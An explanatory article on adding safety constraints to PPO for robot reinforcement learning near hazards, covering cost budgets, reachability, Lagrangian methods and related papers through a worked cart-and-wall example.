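# PPO with safety constraints and reachability analysis for reinforcement-learning agents near hazards

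## Background: PPO, hazards and the difference between safe and recoverable

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning methods, which engineers now use above all to train robots in simulation. PPO by itself has no way to specify states that the agent must never enter, such as those in which a robot arm is inside a person's space or a vehicle is inside a wall. These states make up the hazard, or failure set. To keep an agent out of a hazard, engineers draw mainly on constrained optimisation and reachability analysis. Constrained optimisation puts a limit on some quantity other than reward. Reachability analysis, which comes from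 control theory, identifies the states from which a system can still avoid the hazard.

### The vocabulary, on a cart

A cart rolls along a straight track towards a wall. Its front is $x$ metres from the wall and it moves at $v$ metres per second. Every 0.1 s a controller picks an acceleration $a$, anywhere from −2 m/s² (full braking) to +2 m/s², and holds it until the next choice. One step later the cart is at

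$$x' = x - 0.1\,v - 0.005\,a, \qquad v' = v + 0.1\,a,$$

and it never rolls backwards. The hazard is every state in which $x$ is below zero.

The pair $(x, v)$ is the *state* and the acceleration is the *action*. A *policy* $\pi$ gives each action a probability in each state, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. After each action, the agent receives a numerical *reward*, which here might encourage it to reach a loading mark near the wall quickly. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.1 s, a reward one second away is multiplied by about 0.90, and one ten seconds away by about 0.37.

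A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, a starting distribution and the probabilities of moving from state to state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$.

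The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the same expectation counted from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is that expectation when the first action $a$ is also fixed. The *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better an action does than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the cart can accelerate, brake or coast, that its policy chooses these actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and that they lead on average to 12, 8 and 10 units of future reward. The value of the state is then 10, and the advantages are +2, −2 and 0.

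PPO has to estimate these numbers, so it trains a second neural network, the critic, to predict $V$. The error at each step is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is positive when the step went better than the critic predicted. The advantage estimate adds up these errors backwards along the trajectory, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the rewards the agent received and how much on the critic's predictions.

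### PPO's clipped objective

An obvious way to learn from a batch of experience is to raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the rest. One small step of this is sound. Many steps on the same batch tend to wreck the policy, because the advantages describe the old policy and the new one soon visits other states. PPO reuses each batch several times and removes the incentive to go too far. It maximises

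$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ for an average over the steps in the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action the agent took divided by the old one, so it starts at 1. "Clip" keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

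Take one sample in which the cart accelerated ($\hat A = +2$) and one in which it braked ($\hat A = -2$), each with old probability 0.4:

| Action taken | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Push on this probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate (+2) | 0.60 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| Accelerate (+2) | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | upwards |
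| Brake (−2) | 0.20 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| Brake (−2) | 0.60 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | downwards |

Once the probability of accelerating rises past 0.48 (a ratio of 1.2), its sample contributes no gradient to raise it further. Likewise, the braking sample stops lowering the probability of braking once it falls below 0.32. If an update has moved a probability the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, whose gradient corrects the mistake. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit on the update, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended far worse than random.

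However, clipping does not keep the ratio inside the range. All samples share one network, so an update that improves other samples can push a clipped sample's ratio further out, as can the momentum in common optimisers. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found maximum ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks with $\epsilon = 0.2$. They also proved that a ratio inside the range does not constrain how the policy divides the remaining probability among other actions. If the cart coasted in some state, the new policy could keep the probability of coasting at 0.2, cut braking from 0.4 to 0 and raise accelerating to 0.8, and the ratio for that sample would still be exactly 1.

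Lee (2026) writes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that "PPO clipping is not a safety filter." The formula has no term for the wall. If accelerating earned more reward than average, PPO makes it more likely, whether the agent is 30 metres from the wall or 3, until crashes in the data lower the estimated advantage of accelerating.

### Why so much of this work starts from PPO

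PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), enforces an explicit limit on how far the policy moves at each update. This requires an approximate second-order solve and then a search along the resulting direction. PPO needs only ordinary gradient steps, so adding a safety term takes a few lines of code.

PPO's other attraction is its speed. It is *on-policy*, meaning that it collects a batch of data with the current policy, trains on it for a few passes, then discards it and collects another. This takes a lot of data, but it suits a graphics processor that simulates thousands of robots at once. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of safe reinforcement-learning tasks, reports about 621,000 simulated steps per second for PPO on a robot-arm task, compared with 206,000 for SAC, a popular *off-policy* method, which stores and reuses old experience. At the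 cart's 0.1 s per step, PPO's rate would equal about 17 hours of driving per second.

PPO's lead is no longer secure. *FastTD3* (2025) describes an off-policy method that solves a range of simulated humanoid tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor, and *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) builds on that line of work. The second paper still calls PPO the de facto standard for policies that transfer from simulation to real robots, and often the only algorithm that common software supports. *QTOP* (2026) reported in November 2026 that PPO was still the most common choice in massively parallel training.

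OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization* explains that PPO, an on-policy method, explores by sampling actions from the latest version of its stochastic policy, which usually becomes less random during training. Near a hazard, the agent therefore tends to act most erratically when it knows least about the danger, and it learns to avoid a wall by hitting it. This is harmless in simulation, but on hardware a collision can destroy the robot, and since PPO also needs a great deal of data, *FastTD3* describes fine-tuning it on a real machine as difficult.

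### The fixed penalty, and what replaces it

The simplest remedy is to assign a non-negative cost $c$ to each unsafe step and train PPO on $r - \beta c$ with a fixed weight $\beta$. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

The penalty per crash, $\beta$, is hard to choose because the right value depends on each policy's reward and crash rate. Suppose a fast policy for the cart earns 10 per run but hits the wall in one run out of twenty, while a careful policy earns 9 and never hits it. With the penalty, the fast policy averages $10 - \beta/20$ per run, so training favours the careful policy only if $\beta$ is above 20. If the fast policy crashed only once in a thousand runs, $\beta$ would have to be above 1,000. Nobody knows these rewards and crash rates before training, and they change whenever someone edits the reward function.

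Experiments also show that a penalty weight can be hard to set and may not carry over from one task to another. In one of Achiam and colleagues' simulated tests, a weight of 1 produced policies with very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to collect reward. Tomilin and colleagues kept the weight at 1.0 over eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and called a policy safe if its cost per episode stayed below 25. The final cost was 0.4 on a humanoid task with a speed limit, but 418 on the hardest version of a block-pushing task, only slightly below the 461 reached by PPO with no penalty. On the humanoid task, the penalised policy earned a reward of 1,542, against 1,786 for the best policy within the cost limit, so little, if any, of its low cost came from needless caution.

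Raising the penalty weight until the violations stop can create other problems. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) points out that a low collision penalty leads to reckless movement and a high one discourages exploration. According to *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the reward an agent can collect also grows during training, so a penalty that will be about right at the end may outweigh the reward at the start, and the agent settles early into doing very little. *CSPO* (2026) adds that with a smooth penalty on the excess over a limit, such as its square, the penalised problem generally matches the constrained one only as the weight goes to infinity, and large weights make the gradients noisier.

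*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) argues against letting the convenience of fixed penalties turn a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off. It acknowledges that fixed penalties fit existing training software and often give a serviceable baseline, and that constrained training of neural networks can oscillate or even diverge. The objection to fixed penalties still seems right for hazards, because the designer knows, or ought to know, how much violation is tolerable, and a fixed penalty gives no way to specify that limit.

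A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) does. It is an MDP with a cost signal $c$ and a budget $d$, and it asks for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

There can be several costs, each with its own budget. The designer sets each budget in units that do not depend on the reward, and training has to find the penalty weight that meets it. Each budget limits the expected total cost, so a budget above zero still permits some unsafe steps.

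### Safe now, already lost

When the cart is 3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, it is outside the hazard and has incurred no cost. Full braking slows it by 2 m/s every second, so it needs 4 metres to stop and hits the wall after one second, still moving at 2 m/s. It makes ten decisions in that second, and although each is the best available, the cart would pass a check on its present state every time.

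A state is *safe* if it lies outside the hazard now, and *recoverable* if some policy can keep the agent out of the hazard forever from that state. The recoverable states form the recoverable set, also called the feasible set, the viability kernel or the maximal controlled-invariant safe set. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that must keep its distance from the one in front. If the constraint covers only the next step, a car going far too fast satisfies it until no action can keep the required distance.

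Looking a little further ahead helps only a little. Yang and colleagues simulated emergency braking with a controller that plans a few steps ahead and replans at every step. With a short planning horizon, it crashed from some states in which immediate full braking would have prevented the crash. The number of such states shrank as the horizon grew. The cart has the same problem. At 4 m/s under full braking, it needs 4 metres to stop but covers only 1.75 metres in the first half second, or five steps. A test that checks only whether the cart can stay clear of the wall for the next five steps therefore detects no danger until the cart is closer than 1.75 metres, when it can no longer stop in time.

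This boundary is awkward for PPO because a single randomly sampled action can cross it. At exactly 4 metres and 4 m/s, full braking is just enough to stop the cart in time. If the policy happens to coast for one step, the cart is at 3.6 metres, still moving at 4 m/s, and no later action can keep it from hitting the wall. With full braking from then on, the cart enters the hazard and incurs its first cost fourteen steps after the mistake. The data therefore contain fourteen correct braking actions followed by a crash, and the critic has to learn from many such runs that coasting caused it.

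A state can be recoverable even if the current policy would not recover from it. Suppose a cart's partly trained policy never brakes harder than 1 m/s². The cart needs 8 metres to stop from 4 m/s, so it crashes if it starts braking 6 metres from the hazard, although a better policy would have stopped it with 2 metres to spare. In Yang and colleagues' braking experiments, the set of states from which the learned policy could stay safe started small and grew during training.

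### Two places where safety can enter

One way to add safety is through the training objective. A designer can give PPO a cost budget, or a term built from the recoverable set, so that the policy comes to prefer actions that keep the cart able to stop. This makes unsafe actions less likely, but it doesn't block the ones the policy still chooses, and early in training the policy has not yet learned to avoid them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) makes the same point about reward penalties, which encourage safe behaviour during training without enforcing it.

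A safety layer can also sit between the policy and the actuators and check each proposed action before the agent executes it. If the cart is 4 metres from the hazard and moving at 4 m/s, the layer would reject coasting, since the next state is not recoverable, and brake instead. It can do this from the first step of training, before the policy has learned anything. But the layer needs the recoverable set, or a usable approximation of it, and a model of how the cart responds. If worn brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, the stopping distance from 4 m/s is 5.3 metres, and a layer that still assumes 4 metres will intervene too late.

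## Writing the hazard down as a constraint

A training algorithm needs the hazard expressed as a number it can compute at every step. The *constraint margin* $h(s)$ is at most 0 when the state is outside the hazard and positive when it is inside. For the cart, we can use $h(s) = -x$, which equals −3 when the cart is 3 metres from the wall and +0.1 when it is 10 centimetres into the wall. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) also uses the margin to define a cost, which is 1 when $h(s) > 0$ and 0 otherwise.

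A 0/1 cost is easy to get, since a bumper switch can supply it, but it discards the distance to the hazard. A cart that stops 5 centimetres from the wall and one that stops 5 metres away both get a cost of 0, so the agent learns nothing from near misses. In CRAX, the benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues, the cost is graded, and a walking robot gets a higher cost the deeper its foot lands in a hazard zone. That cost is still zero everywhere outside the zone, so it gives no warning before a violation. The margin does change as the cart approaches the wall, but using it requires somebody to define and measure a distance to the hazard.

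### A budget for the expected total

Most work uses the CMDP constraint, $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$. It needs only the cost signal, but it permits any pattern of unsafe steps whose expected discounted cost is at most $d$.

A common budget is 25 per episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps (100 seconds for the cart) and each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, with no discounting, a policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode just meets the budget. So does a policy with 250 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten and none in the rest, or one that spends every fortieth episode entirely inside the hazard and has no unsafe steps in the rest.

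The strictness of a budget also depends on details of the simulator. If the episode ends when the cart hits the wall, an episode's total cost is at most 1, so a budget of 25 allows a crash in every episode. Tomilin and colleagues apply the same limit of 25 to episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step adds one unit of cost, that limit would allow one unsafe step in eight on the shortest task and one in eighty on the longest.

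*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which it is easy to calculate how much damage varies between episodes. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right stops both. With a limit of 5 on the expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. One episode in six then has no damage, and about one in seven has more than 10 units. If the limit must hold in every episode, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times. Both policies earn 5 on average, so letting the damage vary does not increase the expected reward.

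If the cost is discounted, the same numerical limit can allow many more unsafe steps. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted total is about $0.025/(1-0.99) = 2.5$. An engineer who wants at most 25 unsafe steps, but enters 25 as the limit on the discounted sum, allows a steady cost of 0.25 per step, or 250 unsafe steps per 1,000.

Dividing the budget by ten corrects this only when the cost is spread evenly over the episode. A cart that enters the hazard halfway through and stays there for the last 500 steps has a discounted cost of about 0.65, below the reduced budget of 2.5. The same 500 steps at the start would cost about 99. Tomilin and colleagues write their constraint with a discount but evaluate finished policies on undiscounted cost. In training, they compare the cost per step with 25 divided by the episode length, which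 keeps the limit on the undiscounted scale. Anyone reusing a published budget needs to know whether it applies to discounted or undiscounted cost.

### A limit on the probability of entering the hazard

For a collision, a designer may care only about how often it happens at all:

$$\Pr_\pi\left[h(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } t \le T\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This constraint allows the agent to enter the hazard in a fraction $\delta$ of episodes and ignores how long it then stays there. Measuring it requires only one yes-or-no label per episode, but when failures are rare, a batch may contain few or none. If one episode in a hundred has a crash, a batch of 20 episodes contains no crash 82% of the time.

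PPO works with sums of per-step signals, so the probability limit has to be expressed as a limit on cumulative cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the probability limit to humanoid and aerial robots, notes that a suitable cumulative cost limit can imply it but is not equivalent to it. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the chance of ever entering the hazard is at most the expected cost, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 guarantees a crash rate of at most 1%. But a cart that crashes in one episode out of a hundred and stays in the wall for 500 steps has an expected cost of 5, which is 500 times the budget, even though it satisfies the probability limit. The two limits coincide if only the first entry incurs a cost, for instance because the episode ends there.

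With a discount, the budget has to be tighter still. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) adds a slack to the cumulative constraint so that the $1-\delta$ guarantee holds up to a desired horizon. A simple bound of this kind becomes very tight over long horizons. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an unsafe step at time 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004, so guaranteeing a crash rate of at most 1% from the discounted cost alone would require a budget of about 0.0000004, which is too small to measure from any batch of experience.

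### A constraint at every state

Control engineers usually write safety as

$$h(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t) \le 0.$$

The maximum on the right is the *safety value*, the worst margin on the future trajectory. For a cart that starts braking 6 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, this value is −2 under full braking and +2 under the partly trained policy, which never brakes harder than 1 m/s². Reachability analysis provides ways to compute the safety value without simulating every possible future.

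Yu and colleagues object to expected cost because it averages the danger at one state over the whole trajectory. They argue that a car must keep its distance at every moment, since a good average distance doesn't help if the car collides at a single time step. They are right about collisions. A constraint at every state permits no violations, and because it uses the margin, it distinguishes barely avoiding a hazard from staying well clear of it.

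The constraint may also be impossible to satisfy. No policy can satisfy it at 3 metres and 4 m/s, so it makes sense only for recoverable states. Yu and colleagues also assume deterministic dynamics. If a gust of wind can push the cart into the wall whatever the agent does, no state is recoverable in the strict sense, and the designer has to constrain the probability of a collision instead.

### A remaining budget added to the state

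Some harms are tolerable in small amounts, but only if the total stays within the limit every time. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this as

$$\Pr_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t \le d\right] = 1,$$

where $\gamma_c$ is a separate discount for cost. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats it as one of three common problems in which constraints must hold with certainty even during training, alongside a ban on unsafe states and a limit at each step.

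An ordinary policy is badly placed to meet such a limit because it cannot see how much of the budget it has used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z$ to the state:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}.$$

The agent receives its normal reward while $z \ge 0$ and a fixed penalty at every step once $z$ is negative. Suppose each step of full braking wears the cart's pads and has a cost of 1, with a budget of 25 and $\gamma_c = 1$. One full stop from 4 m/s takes 20 steps and leaves $z = 5$. The agent observes the remaining budget and can brake earlier and more gently next time. Yu and colleagues point out that the budget also fits the every-state form if $h = -z$, which treats overspending like any other hazard.

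The change affects only the environment, so PPO is unchanged. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, Sootla and colleagues ran each trained policy 100 times, with five training seeds per method. PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the budget in every run when $z$ was part of their input. The same algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier (a penalty per unit of cost that training raises while the cost is over budget) exceeded it in some runs. On a double pendulum, a multiplier version of TRPO met its budget on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The dynamics were deterministic, so randomness in them can't explain this difference.

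Because the budget is part of the state, it can also change after training. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them at 40 and 80. These policies did about as well as policies trained for those budgets, except that a few runs exceeded the limit. Training on random budgets between 5 and 100 improved compliance.

The theoretical guarantee needs an infinite penalty for exceeding the safety budget, but real training uses a finite one. In tests by Sootla and colleagues, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, but the number rose again at values of 10,000 and more, which they attribute to numerical problems. Their method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

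Tomilin and colleagues had far less success with Sauté PPO, which met the budget in only 25% of their environments. Its performance seems to depend heavily on $\gamma_c$. On a navigation task where plain PPO had a cost of about 100, Sauté PPO's cost was 99.8 at $\gamma_c = 0.95$ and 93.6 at 0.99. At 0.999 the cost fell to 0.2, but the reward fell from 34.6 to −0.6.

The update formula suggests a reason. Dividing by 0.99 makes the remaining budget grow by about 1% per step, so an agent with $z = 25$ can use 0.25 at every step indefinitely, or 250 over 1,000 steps. At 0.999 it can use 0.025 per step, which gives the intended 25 over 1,000 steps. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_c$ to 1 in all their experiments, a value that Tomilin and colleagues did not try. However, the agent's abandoning the task at 0.999 gives little reason to expect that 1 would work.

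### A rule about the order of events

Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier in a run. Suppose the cart must stop at a checkpoint before going within 5 metres of the wall. Its current position and speed do not determine whether it stopped there, so no function $h(x, v)$ can express the rule.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express rules that depend on earlier events. It combines true-or-false statements about the state with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). "G not-collision" forbids collisions, and the cart's rule becomes "not-near U stopped". *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns such rules into costs in a method called PPO-LTL. Software translates each rule into an automaton, a small machine with a few internal states, which for the cart could be "not yet stopped", "stopped"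 and "violated". The automaton follows the run step by step and issues a cost when the agent breaks the rule. PPO-LTL weights each rule's cost, adds them up, and uses a multiplier to train the agent against a cost budget. The agent also observes the automaton's state, which records the history each rule depends on.

The rule needs a reliable detector for each of its statements, such as "stopped" or "near". The behavior it permits depends on the constraint applied to the costs. Here the constraint limits the expected total cost, so even a precise rule is enforced rather loosely.

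The experimental evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions, one strict and one relaxed, with three training seeds each. In Zones, where a robot must visit coloured areas in a permitted order, the two versions hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for plain PPO and 6.0% for PPO with a multiplier but no temporal rules. These differences are within the spread between seeds. The published table for Zones also doesn't report how often each method broke the temporal rules, which is the most relevant comparison because reducing wall hits was never the rules' main purpose.

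In CARLA, a driving simulator, the strict version had a collision rate of 0.143 (±0.110), against 0.262 (±0.115) for plain PPO. The relaxed version had a rate of 0.170 and completed 23.6% of its routes, compared with 1.3% for plain PPO. But the same table lists 154 collisions for the strict version and 8 for plain PPO, which is hard to reconcile with the strict version's lower rate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the collision rule, the rate was 0.159, almost the same as with the rule. The method is a sensible way to write down complicated rules, and it added only about 4% to training time in Zones, but these results do not establish that it makes driving safer.

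### Why not set the budget to zero?

Most of the difficulties above disappear when the budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means the agent enters the hazard with probability zero, with or without a discount. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a zero budget is the right formulation wherever any violation is catastrophic. In their view, a positive budget confuses the safety requirement with a setting that someone tunes until training works.

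Standard methods train badly when the cost budget is zero. The Lagrange multiplier falls only when the cost is below the budget, and the cost is never negative, so the multiplier can only rise. If it starts low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, it can't come back down.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues built on TRPO, has another weakness. When it cannot find a nearby policy within the budget, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible. For example, a cart might earn reward near the wall but still brake badly there. The fastest way to reduce crashes is to stop approaching the wall, and then the cart never learns to brake. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO gets stuck like this in a small example.

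Their own method, safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO), sets a weaker requirement for each update. It calculates two steps of the permitted size, one that raises reward the most and one that lowers cost the most. It then mixes them, giving the reward step as much weight as it can while keeping at least 75% of the largest available cost reduction. Suppose the cost step would lower the expected cost by 4 and the reward step would raise it by 2. The mixture must lower it by at least 3, so the reward step gets a weight of one sixth: $\tfrac{5}{6}(-4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(2) = -3$. Once no step can reduce the cost further, the whole update goes to raising reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and exact calculations, this method converges to the lowest achievable cost and the best reward available at that cost.

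They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods, all with a cost limit of 0, on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated safety tasks. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five seeds. Instead of average cost alone, they report the share of episodes without a single violation, and a "safe reward" that counts the reward of any episode with a violation as zero. Each cell below gives the share of fully safe episodes, then the safe reward:

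| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO with a multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 86%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 59%, −0.29 | 77%, −1.2 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 65%, −0.13 | 93%, −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 47%, 1.3 | 86%, −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 45%, 1.2 | 82%, −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 58%, 510 | 100%, 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 57%, 18 | 99%, −3.8 |

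On the Goal and Push tasks, CPO stays safe largely by not attempting the task. The reward there is negative when a robot moves away from its goal, and videos of Car Goal show CPO's robot avoiding the area where the goals and hazards are. The safe reward means little without the share of safe episodes, because a policy that violated the constraint in every episode would score 0, which is better than CPO's −1.3.

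SB-TRPO does the task and is safer than PPO with a multiplier on all seven tasks, but on the two Goal tasks about a third of its episodes still contain a violation. Its average cost on Point Goal is 18, which would count as safe under the usual limit of 25, but the episodes with violations must average about 56. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

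Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the other methods a budget of 15. On Swimmer Velocity, CPO's share of fully safe episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%. Results on Point Goal were more mixed. With reward constrained policy optimisation, a multiplier method, the share of safe episodes fell from 85% to 71%, but safe reward rose from about zero to 1.0. That is close to SB-TRPO's 68% and 1.6. A positive budget can therefore help a method that would otherwise learn nothing useful, but the right value varies by task. They put the level of violation needed for learning at around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on the speed-limit tasks.

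### Which form to choose

Budgets suit harms such as wear and energy use, which accumulate, where each unit does about as much harm as the last and zero is neither possible nor desirable. A robot that handles objects has to touch things, and a few light knocks may be acceptable if it finishes the job. Wagner and colleagues accept expected-cost budgets for uses like these. Tomilin and colleagues add that a car with limited sensors among unpredictable pedestrians cannot always be perfectly safe, so the aim is to minimise unsafe behaviour. Designers also need an adjustable limit to find out how it trades off against reward. When Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO with a multiplier, tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lost substantially more reward than loosening it to 35 gained.

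None of this justifies a budget of 25 for collisions. If one entry into the hazard destroys the robot or injures somebody, the 25th unsafe step hardly matters, and an average over episodes hides the probability of a collision, which the designer most needs to know. The pedestrian example supports a limit on that probability, with $\delta$ based on what the public or a regulator will accept, not on which value worked well in training.

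The choice comes down to how the harm arises:

- If harm accumulates and only the long-run average matters, use an expected budget, without a discount if possible.
- If the total must stay within its limit on every run, as with a battery that has to last the mission, put the remaining budget in the state.
- If a single entry is the harm, require $h(s) \le 0$ at every state and supply a margin. Where chance makes certainty impossible, limit the probability of entry instead.
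- If the order of events matters, add an automaton to keep track of it, then apply one of the limits above to its output.

The cart needs two constraints, $h(s) \le 0$ at every state for the wall and a budget on expected brake wear. The wall constraint takes precedence, so a cart that has used up its wear allowance should still brake as hard as it can to avoid the wall.

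## Training PPO to stay within a cost budget

The standard way to train PPO against a cost budget is PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the price per unit of cost, after every batch of experience. The method looks for a solution of

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right),$$

where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost. If a policy is over budget, the minimisation can raise $\lambda$ without limit and make the expression as bad as it likes, so the best policy must lie within the budget. PPO-Lagrangian approximates this by taking a small step on the policy, then a small step on $\lambda$.

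### One update of PPO-Lagrangian

Suppose the cart gets a cost of 1 for every step inside the wall, with the benchmarks' usual budget of 25 per episode, undiscounted. One update has five steps:

1. **Collect rollouts.** The current policy drives the cart for a batch of episodes. The software records the reward and cost of each step and averages the total cost per episode, which here comes to 60.
2. **Fit two critics.** The ordinary critic learns to predict future reward, and a second network, the cost critic, learns to predict future cost.
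3. **Combine the advantages.** Each critic gives an advantage for every action taken, $A_R$ for reward and $A_C$ for cost. PPO receives $A = (A_R - \lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$.
4. **Take the clipped update.** PPO's usual objective runs on $A$ for several passes over the batch.
5. **Update the multiplier.** With a step size $\eta$, the new value is $\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(60 - 25)\right)$.

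Take one action, accelerating near the wall, with $A_R = 1$ and $A_C = 2$. It earns one unit more reward than the policy's average in that state and leads to two more unsafe steps. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\lambda$ rises by 0.35 per update as long as the measured cost stays at 60:

| Updates so far | $\lambda$ | Combined advantage | Effect on accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | encouraged |
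| 1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | weakly encouraged |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.24 | discouraged |
| 3 | 1.05 | −0.54 | discouraged |

The sign changes at $\lambda = 0.5$, where two units of cost outweigh one unit of reward.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain two of these choices. They keep the critics separate because $\lambda$ can change quickly, and a single critic trained on $r - \lambda c$ would be out of date after each change. They divide by $1+\lambda$ because a large multiplier would otherwise make the policy updates too large. At $\lambda = 9$, the update weights reward by 0.1 and cost by 0.9.

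If an implementation normalises $A_R$ and $A_C$ separately, $\lambda$ is no longer in units of reward per unit of cost, and the combined advantage of the action above may change sign at a different value of $\lambda$. Some implementations also clip the reward and cost terms separately instead of clipping their combination. If an action raises both reward and cost, separate clipping pulls the probability ratio back when it leaves the permitted range, whereas clipping the combined advantage may only stop pushing it further out.

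It is easy to get the units of the multiplier's step size wrong. Tomilin and colleagues use a step size of 3 in CRAX, but they measure cost per time step. In a 1,000-step episode, an excess of 35 over the budget is 0.035 per time step, so one update raises $\lambda$ by about 0.1. In code that measures cost per episode, the same step size would raise $\lambda$ by 105.

### Why the cost overshoots and oscillates

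The multiplier responds to the sum of all past violations, and that sum keeps growing until the cost is back at the budget. By then $\lambda$ can be much too high. A toy calculation shows the effect. Suppose every policy update changes the cart's cost by $10(0.5 - \lambda)$, with zero as the minimum, so the cost rises when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and falls when it is above. With a starting cost of 60 and the same multiplier step of 0.01, the cost develops as in the first row of numbers:

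| Update | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, ordinary multiplier | 60 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 43 | 33 |
| Cost, with a proportional term of 0.05 | 60 | 4 | 28 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 25 |

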